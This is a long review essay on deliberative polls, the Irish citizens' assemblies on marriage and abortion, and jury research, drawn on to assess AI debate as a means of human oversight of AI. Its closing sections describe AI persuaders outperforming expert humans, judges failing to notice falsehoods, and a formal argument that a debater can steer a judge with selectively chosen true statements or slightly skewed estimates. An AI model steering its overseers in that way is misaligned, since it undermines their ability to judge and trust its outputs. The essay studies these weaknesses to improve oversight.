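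A few complaints can't show how biased the jury's information was, but they suggest that people react against pressure they can see. Diamond and Zeisel similarly thought that listeners discount what a known partisan tells them. Participants are less likely to react when an expert they have never heard of is missing.

### Taking the weekend apart in New Haven

Most studies of deliberative polls compare opinions before and after the whole event, so they can't show which part of it mattered. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, describes an experiment that separated the effects of some of the parts. In March 2002, 133 people from the area around New Haven, Connecticut, spent a weekend discussing whether to expand, maintain or end passenger flights at the local airport, and whether towns should share the property tax they collect from new businesses.

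Everyone received a briefing on both issues at home. On Saturday morning, eight randomly chosen small groups discussed the airport and questioned a panel about it, while the other eight did the same for tax sharing. All the participants then answered the survey again before switching issues in the afternoon. When they retook the survey, the two halves had read the same material and differed only in which issue they had discussed.

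The table shows average views on tax sharing, on a scale from −1 (strong support for each town keeping its own revenue) to 1 (strong support for sharing by voluntary agreement or with state incentives).

| | First interview | After Saturday morning | End of weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed tax sharing first | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Discussed the airport first | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.23 |

Those who had spent the morning discussing tax sharing changed their views a lot, and the others hardly changed theirs until they discussed it too. The briefing alone seems to have had little effect, perhaps because people didn't absorb it. The share of correct answers to two factual questions about tax sharing rose from 24 to 64 per cent in the half that had discussed it, but only from 27 to 34 per cent in the other half.

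Support for expanding the airport, by contrast, fell by 0.17 among people who had discussed the airport that morning and by 0.09 among those who hadn't, a difference that was not significant. Farrar and colleagues think most of this change happened at home, as people read the briefing and talked to friends and family. They point out that the main local newspaper had published 74 articles about the airport in the previous year but mentioned tax sharing only seven times, so people had already thought more about the airport than about tax sharing.

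This explanation is plausible, but the experiment was too small to establish it. Judging by the standard errors, the morning session's effect on airport views could have been from slightly negative to about 0.27, nearly as large as the effect on tax sharing. The published version, *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), adds that across seven deliberative polls, opinions changed less when participants knew more beforehand (a correlation of −0.61). Seven polls is a small sample for a correlation, but the result is consistent with the explanation.

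Discussion also made people's rankings of the options fit together better, which matters for a procedure that compares two answers at a time. Suppose three judges rank speed limits of 30, 40 and 50 for a town. From best to worst, the first judge ranks them 30, 40, 50, the second 40, 50, 30, and the third 50, 30, 40. By two votes to one, 30 beats 40, 40 beats 50, and 50 beats 30. If the town debated two of the limits and then put the winner against the third, the final result would depend on which pair came first.

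The cycle comes from the last judge, who likes 50 best but prefers 30 to 40. If this judge put 40 second, all three rankings would be single-peaked, meaning that each judge likes a limit less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. A limit of 40 would then beat both alternatives. Farrar and colleagues measured the largest share of people whose rankings were single-peaked along the same ordering of the options. After the morning session, that share had risen from 47 to 78 per cent among those who had discussed tax sharing, and from 56 to 63 per cent among the others. People may have worked out how the options relate to one another or, as Farrar and colleagues acknowledge, adopted an order that politicians and experts already use.

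### A video and a national event in Tanzania

Sandefur and colleagues separated the effects of information and deliberation on a larger scale. They interviewed 2,001 adults across Tanzania and showed the half-hour video to 702 of them, chosen at random. They then invited 401 of these viewers, also chosen at random, to a two-day event in Dar es Salaam, and 370 came. Participants discussed gas policy in groups of about fifteen and questioned experts. Some weeks later, the researchers interviewed 93 per cent of the original sample again by phone.

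The table shows the average effect of each treatment compared with people in places where nobody saw the video, in standard deviations.

| | Video only | Video and event |
|---|---|---|
| Support for exporting gas | −0.02 | 0.27 |
| Support for saving the revenue | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Support for cash payments to households | −0.01 | −0.29 |
| Support for spending on social services over infrastructure | 0.03 | 0.13 |
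| Support for transparency and oversight | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Knowledge about the gas | 0.13 | 0.33 |

People learned from the video, but it didn't detectably change their views on any policy. The event changed their views on exports, cash payments and social spending, and probably on transparency. People wanted to spend the money rather than save it, and neither the video nor the event changed that. The published version, *Democratic Deliberation and the Resource Curse* (2022), concludes that deliberation, not information, caused the changes.

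That conclusion goes further than the design allows. The event gave people two days of expert answers as well as discussion, which is far more information than people got from only the video. Sandefur and colleagues describe the two groups' gains in knowledge as statistically indistinguishable, but their own estimates, 0.13 and 0.33, look quite different. The experiment shows that a short balanced video is a poor substitute for the event, but not whether people changed their minds by talking to one another or by questioning experts.

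The results on cash payments are also hard to interpret. Poorer participants, who began as the strongest supporters, seem to have turned against the payments more than richer ones did, though this difference might not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. They may have decided that schools and clinics would do more for them than cash, or they may have deferred to experts who needed the money less. Sandefur and colleagues found no sign that people moved towards the views of the wealthier members of their group or of the person running it, but they didn't test whether people moved towards the views of the experts on the panel.

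### Opinions that moved before the discussion

In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), Goodin and Niemeyer studied an Australian citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, a controversial road through a rainforest. The jurors visited the road, received briefings and heard witnesses before formally discussing what to do. Their attitudes changed more during this information phase than during the discussion.

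Landemore and Mercier (2012) report in *Talking It Out With Others vs. Deliberation Within* that by the end of the information phase, jurors who had worried about damage to the nearby coral reefs were less worried, and so were those who had thought the road essential for tourism and remote towns. The only attitude that changed as much during the discussion was jurors' fear that any decision would leave them worse off, which lessened. Three-quarters of the jurors considered discussion the least important reason for changing their minds.

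Goodin and Niemeyer concluded that much of deliberation happens inside people's heads, as they imagine other points of view. Landemore and Mercier object that the jurors talked to one another throughout the information phase, over lunch and when choosing questions for the witnesses. The survey also called that phase "information", which may have affected what the jurors gave credit to. The jurors also knew they would soon have to defend their views, which could have made them listen harder. These are good objections, although Mercier is also defending his own theory that people reason better with others than alone.

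The Australian and Tanzanian results seem to conflict because the researchers divided the process in different places. The Australian study counted questioning witnesses as information, while the Tanzanian and New Haven studies counted it as part of deliberation. In all three, opinion moved most in a stage when people could question experts in person. It moved little when Tanzanians only watched a video, when New Haven participants had only read about tax sharing, and when the Australian jurors discussed the road without witnesses. The airport is a partial exception, and the Australian jurors had also seen the road for themselves. Still, live questioning of experts most likely accounts for much of the change in opinion.

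This would be encouraging for AI debate, since two debaters are more like a panel of competing experts than like a discussion group. But a debate judge is like a participant who hears the experts without joining a small group, and none of these experiments included such participants. Researchers could add them to a deliberative poll fairly cheaply by having some people watch the panels and answer the survey but skip the discussions.

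### What "balanced" can mean

If the experts have this much influence, it matters what organisers mean by a balanced panel. They might want to give each side equal time, give each view time in proportion to the number of experts who hold it, or find a panel that every side accepts, but these aims often conflict.

Suppose 18 of 20 road-safety researchers think a lower speed limit would reduce injuries, and the town has an hour for the subject. With equal time, each view gets 30 minutes, and listeners may think the researchers are evenly divided. With proportional time, the majority gets 54 minutes and the minority six, which may be too short to explain a sound objection. The drivers' association might reject a session that gives its expert only six minutes, and the residents' association might reject one that hides how few researchers agree with that expert. The two could end up approving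 a session that leaves out the injury forecast altogether.

Proportional time makes more sense for the forecast than for the value question. The researchers know more than the public about what causes injuries, but not about how many minutes of delay are worth accepting to prevent one. A reasonable compromise is to tell listeners that researchers divide 18 to two on the forecast, and give the sides equal time on how to weigh injuries against delay. Someone still has to decide which claims are factual, and each side will want its own moral assumptions to count as facts.

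The organisers must also decide who counts as an expert. Economists whom Sandefur and colleagues consulted thought Tanzania would benefit from exporting its gas. The 124 members of the country's policy elite who answered a survey supported using the gas to generate electricity at home more strongly than ordinary citizens did. Whether a panel leaned towards exports or domestic use would therefore have depended on whether it reflected the economists' views or the elite's.

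On a moral question, a panel's balance can depend heavily on which professions its experts come from. Assisted dying, which France put to a citizens' convention in 2022 and 2023, is an example. Suppose the organisers of such a convention give most seats on a panel to doctors who care for dying patients, because they know best how far treatment can relieve suffering. If most of these doctors oppose assisted dying, participants will find it hard to tell whether they are hearing medical experience or the profession's own ethics. Giving half the seats to patients who want the choice would add experience the doctors lack. Disabled people who fear pressure to die could then reasonably ask for seats too, and the organisers could not work out how many seats each group should have by counting experts.

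Whether every side accepts a briefing depends on which groups the organisers count as sides. Drivers and residents might both approve one that never mentions closing the main road to cars. Organisers could include any position that, say, 5 per cent of participants support in the first survey, so that the committee doesn't choose the positions alone. But this rule would miss bus passengers from the next village, who aren't in the sample, and proposals nobody has heard of yet. Letting anyone affected submit a position would help, though the committee would then have to reject some submissions and should publish its reasons.

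### A curated briefing or rival advocates

A vetted briefing has some of the strengths of the neutral reports in the 1973 fact-buying experiment. It doesn't reward the more skilful speaker, and it can include a fact that hurts both sides or an option neither of them wants. But participants can't see what the committee removed. If each interest group can veto sentences, the committee may cut a true and important statement because it embarrasses somebody.

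Rival advocates have no such veto, so a debater who finds the missing statement useful can make it, and the opponent has to answer. But advocates will leave out whatever helps neither of them and, as in the fact-buying experiment, can make uneven evidence look more even than it is. What they include also depends on their skill and access to evidence, so a weak debater can leave out as much as a committee would.

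A town could use both methods by giving the judge a vetted briefing on the facts and allowing the AI debaters to challenge it. The judge could check the debaters' claims against the briefing, and the debaters would have a reason to look for mistakes in it. But the judge might trust the briefing too much because the committee approved it, and treat a justified challenge as a partisan trick.

Researchers could test whether debaters correct a faulty briefing. They would write a full briefing on the speed limit and a second version that omits one important consideration, such as the delay to buses. Each judge would read one version, and some would then hear a debate before deciding. If debate corrects omissions, the two versions should lead to more similar verdicts among judges who heard a debate than among those who didn't. The researchers wouldn't need to know the right speed limit, but they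 would need to omit a consideration that both sides agree is important.

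## The Irish assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion

In Ireland, two bodies made up mainly of randomly chosen citizens voted on whether to recommend changing the constitution. The Convention on the Constitution considered same-sex marriage in 2013, and the Citizens' Assembly considered abortion in 2016 and 2017. The electorate later voted on changes that followed from their recommendations, whereas most deliberative polls end with survey results.

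According to Saintraint and Suiter (2024), political parties first proposed such bodies before the 2011 election to rebuild voters' trust after the 2008 recession. Neither body could change anything itself. Only a referendum can amend the Irish constitution, and parliament (the Oireachtas) decides what to put to one.

### One weekend on same-sex marriage

The Convention had 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chairman, Tom Arnold. A polling company chose the citizens at random from the electoral register and balanced them by sex, age, region, social class and occupation. Parties nominated the politicians in proportion to their strength in parliament.

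The Convention dealt with same-sex marriage on 13 and 14 April 2013 (Convention on the Constitution, 2013). On Saturday morning, members heard barristers explain the law and an academic discuss family life. After lunch, three groups had half an hour to argue for same-sex marriage, and then the Irish Catholic Bishops' Conference, the Evangelical Alliance and the Knights of St Columbanus had half an hour to argue against it. Members talked at small tables between these sessions and later questioned a panel of campaigners and commentators. They reviewed a draft ballot on Sunday morning and voted before lunch.

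Members supported same-sex marriage by 79 votes to 19, with one giving no opinion. They voted 78 to 17 to say that the state "shall" pass laws providing for it, rather than "may", which would have let parliament do nothing. They also asked, by 81 to 12, for new laws on parentage and guardianship. They discussed a question about religious freedom but decided to leave it off the ballot.

Some people had worried that the politicians, who were used to public speaking, would dominate. The ballot was secret, so the totals don't show how the politicians and the citizens each voted. But even if all 33 politicians and the chairman voted yes, at least 45 of the 66 citizens must have done so too. The politicians could still have influenced them in discussion. The Convention on the Constitution's *Conclusions and final recommendations* lists equality of voice among the organisers' principles.

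The lower house of parliament discussed the report in December 2013, and in May 2015 voters approved same-sex marriage by 62 per cent to 38. On the same day they rejected another of the Convention's recommendations, a lower minimum age for presidential candidates, by almost three to one, so a recommendation from citizens was not enough to win a referendum.

### Five weekends on abortion

In 1983, two-thirds of Irish voters approved the Eighth Amendment, which added Article 40.3.3 to the constitution. The article acknowledged "the right to life of the unborn" and the equal right to life of the mother (Carolan, 2017, *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*). In 2016, Irish law allowed abortion only when the woman's life was at risk.

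The Citizens' Assembly had 99 citizens and no politicians, and was chaired by a Supreme Court judge, Mary Laffoy. *'Systematizing' constitutional deliberation* (Farrell, Suiter and Harris, 2018) reports that recruiters went door to door to find members who matched the population in sex, age, social class and region. They also recruited 99 substitutes.

The Assembly spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017. Members received briefing papers in advance and heard from legal, medical and ethical experts, some of whom disagreed with one another. They also heard from campaign groups and listened to personal testimony from women. They sat at tables of seven or eight, each with a trained facilitator, and changed tables after every weekend. The public sent more than 12,000 submissions on abortion, compared with eight when the Assembly later considered fixed-term parliaments.

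### How the order of the ballots mattered

At the final weekend, members voted on a series of questions, and each result determined what they would vote on next. The Citizens' Assembly (2017) transcript records the first three ballots.

| Question | Winning answer | Losing answer | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep Article 40.3.3 in full? | No: 79 | Yes: 12 | Not offered |
| Delete it, or replace or amend it? | Replace or amend: 50 | Delete: 39 | 2 |
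| Who should set the law? | Parliament: 51 | The constitution, limiting parliament: 38 | 3 |

A vote to keep the article would have ended the process. Members voted for change, but the twelve who had opposed it could still vote on what the change should be. At least ten of them must have done so, since only two people gave no opinion on the second ballot. If all twelve voted to replace or amend the article, the members who wanted change had preferred deletion by 39 to 38. The votes of the twelve may therefore have decided the result, though there is a good case for letting the losers of one ballot vote in the next, since they have to live under the new law too.

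For many members, the choice between deletion and replacement in the second ballot depended on how they expected courts to interpret deletion. Brian Murray, a barrister, had told the Assembly that there were at least three possibilities: parliament might be free to write whatever abortion law it wanted, the unborn might regain any implied rights they had before 1983, or a woman's rights to privacy and autonomy might prevail. Murray thought the first was most likely, but nobody could be certain. A member who wanted parliament to decide could therefore vote for deletion and accept the risk, or vote for replacement and hope for a clause that gave parliament the power explicitly. The Irish Times' *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion* reports that one woman had chosen reform over repeal because of the legal advice, and was no longer sure the advice was right.

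The explicit clause won when it was offered on the third ballot, but it may have been the first choice of very few people. If all 39 people who had wanted deletion then voted to give parliament the power, only 12 of the 51 votes came from anyone else. In that case, a single vote on all three options might have produced 39 votes for deletion, 38 for limits in the constitution and 12 for the explicit clause.

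The clause could still have been the best compromise, but the Assembly never held the direct vote between it and deletion that would have tested this. The result would have depended on the 38 members who wanted constitutional limits. Some of them might have preferred deletion, since it left a chance that courts would revive the older rights of the unborn. If six of them had, deletion would have won by 45 to 44.

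As with the three judges who ranked speed limits differently, the result may have depended on which two options members compared first. Asking members to rank all three options at the start would have shown whether the order mattered.

### Arguments over advice and wording

Before the third vote, a member speaking for about 13 others complained that the chair, Laffoy, had put too much emphasis on the uncertain consequences of deletion just before the second vote. The member read out the opinion of another legal scholar, Mairead Enright, who expected courts to balance protection of the foetus against women's rights to health and autonomy. Laffoy replied that she had only said the consequences were uncertain, and refused to hold the second vote again. Other members objected to lobbying in the room, and one said it was "a farce" to claim that anyone had been misled.

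Members heard Enright's view after they had voted. An opposing AI debater might have helped, because in defending deletion it would have had every reason to present that view before the vote. The result might have been the same, since Enright's forecast was uncertain too, but members would have known that lawyers disagreed about how the courts would respond.

Members could also propose changes to the ballots, and they changed the third to mention the rights of the pregnant woman as well as "any rights of the unborn". One member wanted to end the winning option after the words "termination of pregnancy", so that it mentioned nobody's rights. The Assembly's lawyers, including Oran Doyle and Rachael Walsh, warned that courts might then find rights of the unborn elsewhere in the constitution and use them to restrict parliament. Laffoy didn't put the proposal to a vote. But the clause that voters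 approved in 2018 says only that the law may provide for "the regulation of termination of pregnancy", which is very close to what this member had suggested.

The last ballot asked when abortion should be legal. For each possible reason, members could choose never, up to 12 weeks, up to 22 weeks, no time limit, or no opinion. The draft listed eight reasons. Members asked for more, such as "socio-economic reasons" (TheJournal.ie), and the final version listed 13.

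The percentages depend on how people who gave no opinion are counted. The Assembly left them out, while newDemocracy's *Citizens' Assembly abortion voting more nuanced than it first appeared* (2017) counts them as not supporting abortion for the reason being voted on. By the stricter count, 93 per cent supported abortion when there was a real and substantial physical risk to the woman's life.

The Assembly reported that 64 per cent of its members thought abortion should be legal without requiring a particular reason. Of these, 48 per cent chose a limit of 12 weeks, 44 per cent chose 22 weeks and 8 per cent wanted no limit. Anyone who accepts abortion at 22 weeks presumably accepts it at 12, so the whole 64 per cent supported a limit of at least 12 weeks. Only about 33 per cent of members supported 22 weeks or more, so 12 weeks was the longest limit on the ballot with majority support.

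However, 12 weeks might not have been the longest limit that a majority would have accepted. One of the Assembly's medical advisers explained that most women know they are pregnant by 12 weeks and can still end the pregnancy with medication, while a foetus may be born alive after 22. A member asked why there was no option of 18 weeks. If slightly more than half of those who chose 12 weeks would have chosen 18, 18 weeks would have had a majority. The same problem would arise if an AI debate offered a judge speed limits of 30 and 50 kilometres an hour but not 40.

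After the Assembly reported in June 2017, a parliamentary committee also recommended a liberal law. In May 2018, 66.4 per cent of voters approved the change to the constitution, and parliament then legalised abortion on request up to 12 weeks.

### Changed minds or an existing majority

There is little direct evidence that careful discussion changed the members' minds. The secret ballots recorded only members' final positions. Farrell and colleagues surveyed members after every meeting, but the results they report concern the quality of the discussions, which members could rate highly without having changed their opinions. Most members felt free to speak and thought that others respected their views, though they were less sure that nobody had dominated.

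The Assembly also had no control group, though the 99 substitutes could have provided one. Like the members, they had agreed to take part, so comparing the two groups would have avoided the main weakness of the comparison in America in One Room. If a lottery had decided who became a member and who became a substitute, researchers could have asked both groups about abortion before the first weekend and again after the last.

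*The death of conservative Ireland?* (Elkink, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) analysed an exit poll of 3,779 people at the 2018 referendum. The poll asked some of them whether three statements about the Assembly were true, such as that it had invited experts. Those who gave more correct answers were more likely to have voted yes, even after the researchers accounted for age, religion, party and attitude to abortion. For someone otherwise equally likely to vote either way, one more correct answer raised the estimated chance of a yes vote from 50 to 59 per cent, or to about 54 per cent if unanswered questions count as wrong.

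This doesn't show that learning about the Assembly persuaded anyone. Supporters of the change had a reason to follow its work, and the researchers couldn't account for general political knowledge because different respondents answered those questions. One of the three statements, that the Assembly had included only citizens who favoured repeal, was also a poor test of knowledge. An opponent who distrusted the Assembly might well have said it was true, and would then have counted as knowing less. Trust in the Assembly made no detectable difference to how people voted, which is hard to explain if voters were following its recommendations.

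The evidence that a majority already existed is stronger. Opinion polls showed strong support for a more liberal law before the Assembly began. In 2018, polls put the yes vote at 70 per cent on average, slightly above the result, so the campaign doesn't seem to have created the majority. The vote also followed long-term changes in Irish society. In 1973, 90 per cent of people went to mass every week, compared with 30 per cent of those in the exit poll. Of the weekly churchgoers, 38 per cent voted yes, compared with 83 per cent of everyone else. Support was 87 per cent among voters under 25 and 30 per cent among those over 75.

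Elkink and colleagues point out that many people doubted whether the Assembly represented the public until the referendum produced a similar result. The match is good evidence that its members weren't far from public opinion, though the Assembly may have brought the public closer by setting the terms of the debate. The Convention was less representative of the public on marriage, since about 80 per cent of its members voted for same-sex marriage, compared with 62 per cent of referendum voters.

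### Cover for politicians

If most voters already wanted change, the assemblies may have mattered mainly because they made it safer for politicians to act. Irish governments had avoided the issue of abortion for decades. When the governing party Fine Gael introduced a very limited abortion law in 2013, several of its members of parliament resigned and formed a rival party. Farrell and colleagues think the Assembly probably included no politicians because many wanted to avoid the subject.

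Doyle and Walsh (2020), in *Deliberation in Constitutional Amendment*, argue that the Assembly built support for a particular reform, abortion on request in the first 12 weeks, and helped legislators resist the usual electoral pressures. Both advised the Assembly, so they aren't neutral judges of its influence. But their claim fits what happened, and parliament could not have learned which time limit to choose from a poll that found general support for a more liberal law.

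Campaigners deserve some of the credit too. In *Reforming abortion law*, de Londras et al. (2018) say that popular demand for repeal and the Assembly's vote both pushed politicians towards a referendum. The government had agreed to set up the Assembly partly because it needed the support of Katherine Zappone, an independent member of parliament who wanted the amendment removed.

Governments have been much slower to act on other recommendations. According to a note from the Citizens' Assembly (2023), the Convention made 18 recommendations that required constitutional change, but the referendums of May 2015 covered only two. By October 2018, the government had responded to the Assembly on abortion and had set up a committee on climate change, but hadn't responded on the Assembly's other three topics. We would expect this if politicians use assemblies when they need help with a difficult decision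 and ignore them otherwise.

So a government's adoption of an AI debate's verdict is weak evidence that the debate was any good. A council that already wanted a lower speed limit might hold a debate and announce the result only if it supported the lower limit.

### Recruitment and balance

The Assembly had trouble keeping its members. It recruited 152 people in all to fill 99 places. Only 76 came to the first meeting and 73 to the last. Farrell and colleagues think paying members for their time would have helped, as Laffoy acknowledged in her final report. People who can give up a dozen weekends without pay may differ from those who can't, even if they match the population in age and class.

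In early 2018, the Assembly's staff discovered that seven new members had not been recruited by the proper random procedure. They announced this and said the results of several close votes on how to run referendums were uncertain. The abortion votes had taken place months earlier, so this failure couldn't have affected them.

Opponents of repeal complained about the speakers. *Citizens' Assembly recommends unrestricted abortion in Ireland*, by the anti-abortion group SPUC, draws attention to Patricia Lohr of BPAS, a British abortion provider, and a speaker from the Guttmacher Institute, an American research body that supports abortion rights. An abortion provider is an obvious source of information about how abortion works, but Lohr's evidence also affected the options members could vote on. The medical adviser who explained the time limits on the ballot said they were based largely on what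 one or two speakers had said, especially Lohr's account of when women seek abortions.

At the start of the final weekend, Laffoy defended the Assembly's decision to begin with facts and not to give each side equal time, except when campaign groups spoke. She believed this had improved the information members received. The approach is a reasonable way to teach people how courts interpret a constitution or what happens at 12 weeks of pregnancy. Her defence is less convincing for the abortion time limits, because choosing which limits to offer is partly a moral decision.

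Much of the published research also comes from people involved in the process. Farrell led the Convention's academic team, and the Assembly's staff partly funded his later research with Suiter and Harris.

### The referendums of March 2024

A later Citizens' Assembly, on gender equality, recommended three more constitutional changes in 2021. One was an explicit reference to gender equality, which the government didn't put to voters. Another was to extend the constitution's protection of families to those not based on marriage. The third was to replace a passage saying that the state should try to ensure that mothers did not have to neglect their "duties in the home" to go out to work. In its place, the members wanted a duty on the state to take reasonable measures to support care at home and in the wider community.

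The government put different wording to voters. Its family amendment would have extended the definition of family to include "other durable relationships", a phrase that critics thought too vague. Under its care amendment, the state would "strive to support" care that family members give one another. This left out care in the wider community, and many disabled people and carers objected that "strive" committed the state to very little. On 8 March 2024, voters rejected the family amendment by 68 per cent to 32 and the care amendment by 74 per cent to 26, although nearly every party in parliament supported both.

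The government had some warning about the second. In 2013, members of the earlier Convention rated how strong the state's duty to carers should be, on a scale from 1 ("endeavour to support") to 5 ("shall support"). Doyle and Walsh report that only 20 per cent chose the weakest version, while 77 per cent chose 3 (a reasonable level of support) or higher.

Voters never voted on the assembly's original recommendation, so the result doesn't show whether the government's changes caused the defeat. Some who found the care amendment too weak might have supported the original. Others opposed the whole idea or voted no because they didn't understand what would change, and a stronger duty might have put off people who worried about its cost. A survey before the vote that showed each version to a randomly chosen half of respondents could have separated these explanations, and the government could have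 learned of the problem in time to change the wording.

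## How human institutions differ from AI debate judged by non-experts

Members of the Irish assembly on abortion met over five weekends, questioned rival experts and could change the ballot. By contrast, the judge of an AI debate usually reads a few hundred words alone and picks one of two answers. Less visible differences include the penalties lawyers face for lying and how often a verdict is used. Most of these differences make the human evidence a weaker guide to AI debate, but a few make it a stronger one, and researchers have begun to test some of them with AI debaters.

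### The gap between advocate and judge

Lawyers know more about a case than jurors, but they talk at a speed jurors can follow. AI debaters may be far more capable than anyone judging them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured part of this gap by having AI systems and people try to change participants' views on ten UK policies in written conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policies and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved opinion 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more.

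Most of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54, and answered almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters did after extra coaching. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense of whether a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

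Nobody in these conversations argued the other side, so they are better evidence about consultancy than about debate. An equally skilled opponent could challenge the inaccurate claims and would cancel much of the advantage in fluency. But both debaters would still be more capable than the judge. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates that oversight by debate succeeds 51.7 per cent of the time when the stronger system is 400 rating points ahead, and less often when that system is stronger still. In chess, a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points in every eleven games.

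A judge also has to check what the debaters say. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports tests of five pairs of AI models, in which the weaker model judged the stronger one's answers to programming problems and logic puzzles. Adding a critic helped in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to report the critic's disagreement as if it were a witness's testimony.

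A judge can test an objection to a computer program by running the program, but no similar test would show that two injuries outweigh a four-minute delay on every bus journey. The closest equivalent is to apply the debater's principle to another case, as Lincoln-Douglas debaters do when they look for a counterexample. For this to work, the judge needs views about the other case and the patience to think about it.

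The agreement between judges and juries is therefore weaker support for AI debate than it first seems. It shows that laypeople usually reach a professional's verdict in an ordinary felony trial, after hearing lawyers with human abilities. The gap in ability also makes rhetorical asymmetry more worrying, because if one side of a question is easier to argue persuasively, a more capable debater will probably find more ways to use that advantage.

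### People judging AI debates

Two experiments tested whether people with mistaken beliefs judge better after an AI debate. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19. The participants judged claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks. In the debates, two copies of the model GPT-4o argued that the claim was true or false, citing sources, and the judge could question them after each round. In consultancy, one copy argued for an answer that had an even chance of being right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

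| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

Overall, judges were ten points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Among sceptics the difference was only 4.7 points and could have been due to chance. Sceptics improved as much after a debate as mainstream judges did, but the two groups responded differently to a consultant. When judges started with the right answer and a consultant argued for the wrong one, only about 40 per cent of mainstream judges kept their answer, compared with 61 per cent of sceptics.

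So the opponent mainly helped by protecting people from a misleading adviser. This fits the tavern-brawl study, in which a second presenter reduced the effect of an expectation of guilt. However, a consultant is probably easier to beat than that study's neutral presenter.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological subjects that few of them knew well, including the history of supersonic airliners. The researchers gave about half the judges a false general belief about their subject, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The judges then chose between two more specific statements before and after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a consultant instead of a debate, accuracy did not change significantly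 (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after).

The size of the benefit is uncertain. The debate group started below the 50 per cent that guessing would produce, so some of its improvement may have been a return to the average. The percentages imply about 90 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, and with groups that small, the final gap of nine points could easily be due to chance. The result is still encouraging alongside the study of COVID-19 claims, which also found a gain, with different debaters and a different subject.

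AI judges gave mixed results. Without any added beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent after debates, but the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5. This matters because a model may have to judge most of the training debates. These models had not learned to predict human verdicts, and training a model to do so might help. Researchers would need to check that the same debates changed its verdicts in the same way as people's.

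Every question in both experiments had a known answer. A judge who changes their mind about masks because a debater quotes a medical journal has probably corrected a mistake. The comparable part of the speed-limit dispute is the forecast of injuries. Neither experiment tested whether debate helps someone decide how much those injuries matter.

### Penalties, disclosure and rules of evidence

A witness who lies in court can go to prison for perjury, and a lawyer who knowingly presents false evidence can lose the right to practise. American prosecutors also have to give the defence evidence that helps the defendant. People outside the original trial enforce these duties, sometimes years later, as when the Supreme Court ordered a new trial for Richard Glossip because prosecutors had not corrected a witness's lie. The usual penalty for an AI debater is losing the debate, which deters only lies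 that the opponent exposes and the judge recognises.

Researchers could add penalties by checking a sample of statements after each debate and reducing the reward for false ones. They could also enforce disclosure better than courts can, because software can record every document an AI debater opens, while a court can't track everything a lawyer reads. In the fact-buying experiment, partisan students disclosed almost nothing that hurt their client. A full record would let the judge or the opponent see what a debater had left out, so AI debate could avoid one of the clearest faults of adversarial procedure. The record would be less useful for moral arguments, since a debater can omit a consideration that it never had to look up.

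Courts also control what jurors hear. The US Federal Rules of Evidence generally admit relevant evidence, but with many exceptions, often for evidence that people may misuse. Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. The jurors who agreed with judges in about three-quarters of trials therefore heard cases from which a judge could remove misleading material. Non-experts lack that protection in an unfiltered AI debate, so jury findings may overstate how reliable they would be at judging one.

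A mediator could screen the debaters' arguments in the same way, or developers could train debaters not to use certain kinds. Such rules would be hard to write for questions of value, because whoever writes them settles part of the moral question. Suppose a debater shows the judge a photograph of a child hurt on the town's main road. A mediator might exclude it because it provokes emotion without adding to the forecast of injuries. Someone else might say that a judge who hasn't pictured an injured child doesn't understand what the forecast means.

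Evidence law is also an uncertain guide to what misleads people. Many of its rules came from lawyers' experience rather than experiments, and lawyers can be wrong about jurors. Some rules also serve purposes other than finding the truth. For example, a lawyer's conversations with a client are usually confidential because clients need to speak freely, even though the conversations might show what happened.

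AI debate could easily copy one protection from the courtroom, where everyone knows that the lawyers are partisan. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people a chatbot was trying to persuade them reduced its effect by at least two points on each of the 60 political issues in the study. This supports Diamond and Zeisel's suggestion that listeners discount what a known partisan says. Judges in AI debate should therefore know that the debaters are advocates.

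### True statements that steer a judge

A debater can influence a judge without saying anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* considers a dispute over whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater arguing that the bridge is unsafe is right and should win, but it can choose among many sets of true statements that would win. To also lead the judge to blame the owners, it can pick evidence of damage that points to neglected maintenance. The judge then reaches the correct verdict about the bridge but also forms a view about the owners that nobody debated.

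In the formal model behind this argument, one debater reports a long series of estimates, which its opponent can challenge. Honest estimates contain some random error, so the opponent can win a challenge only if an estimate is far enough off. A debater who shifts every estimate slightly in one direction stays within that limit and wins about as often as an honest one. Each estimate reveals very little about the second matter, but the judge can infer more as the estimates accumulate.

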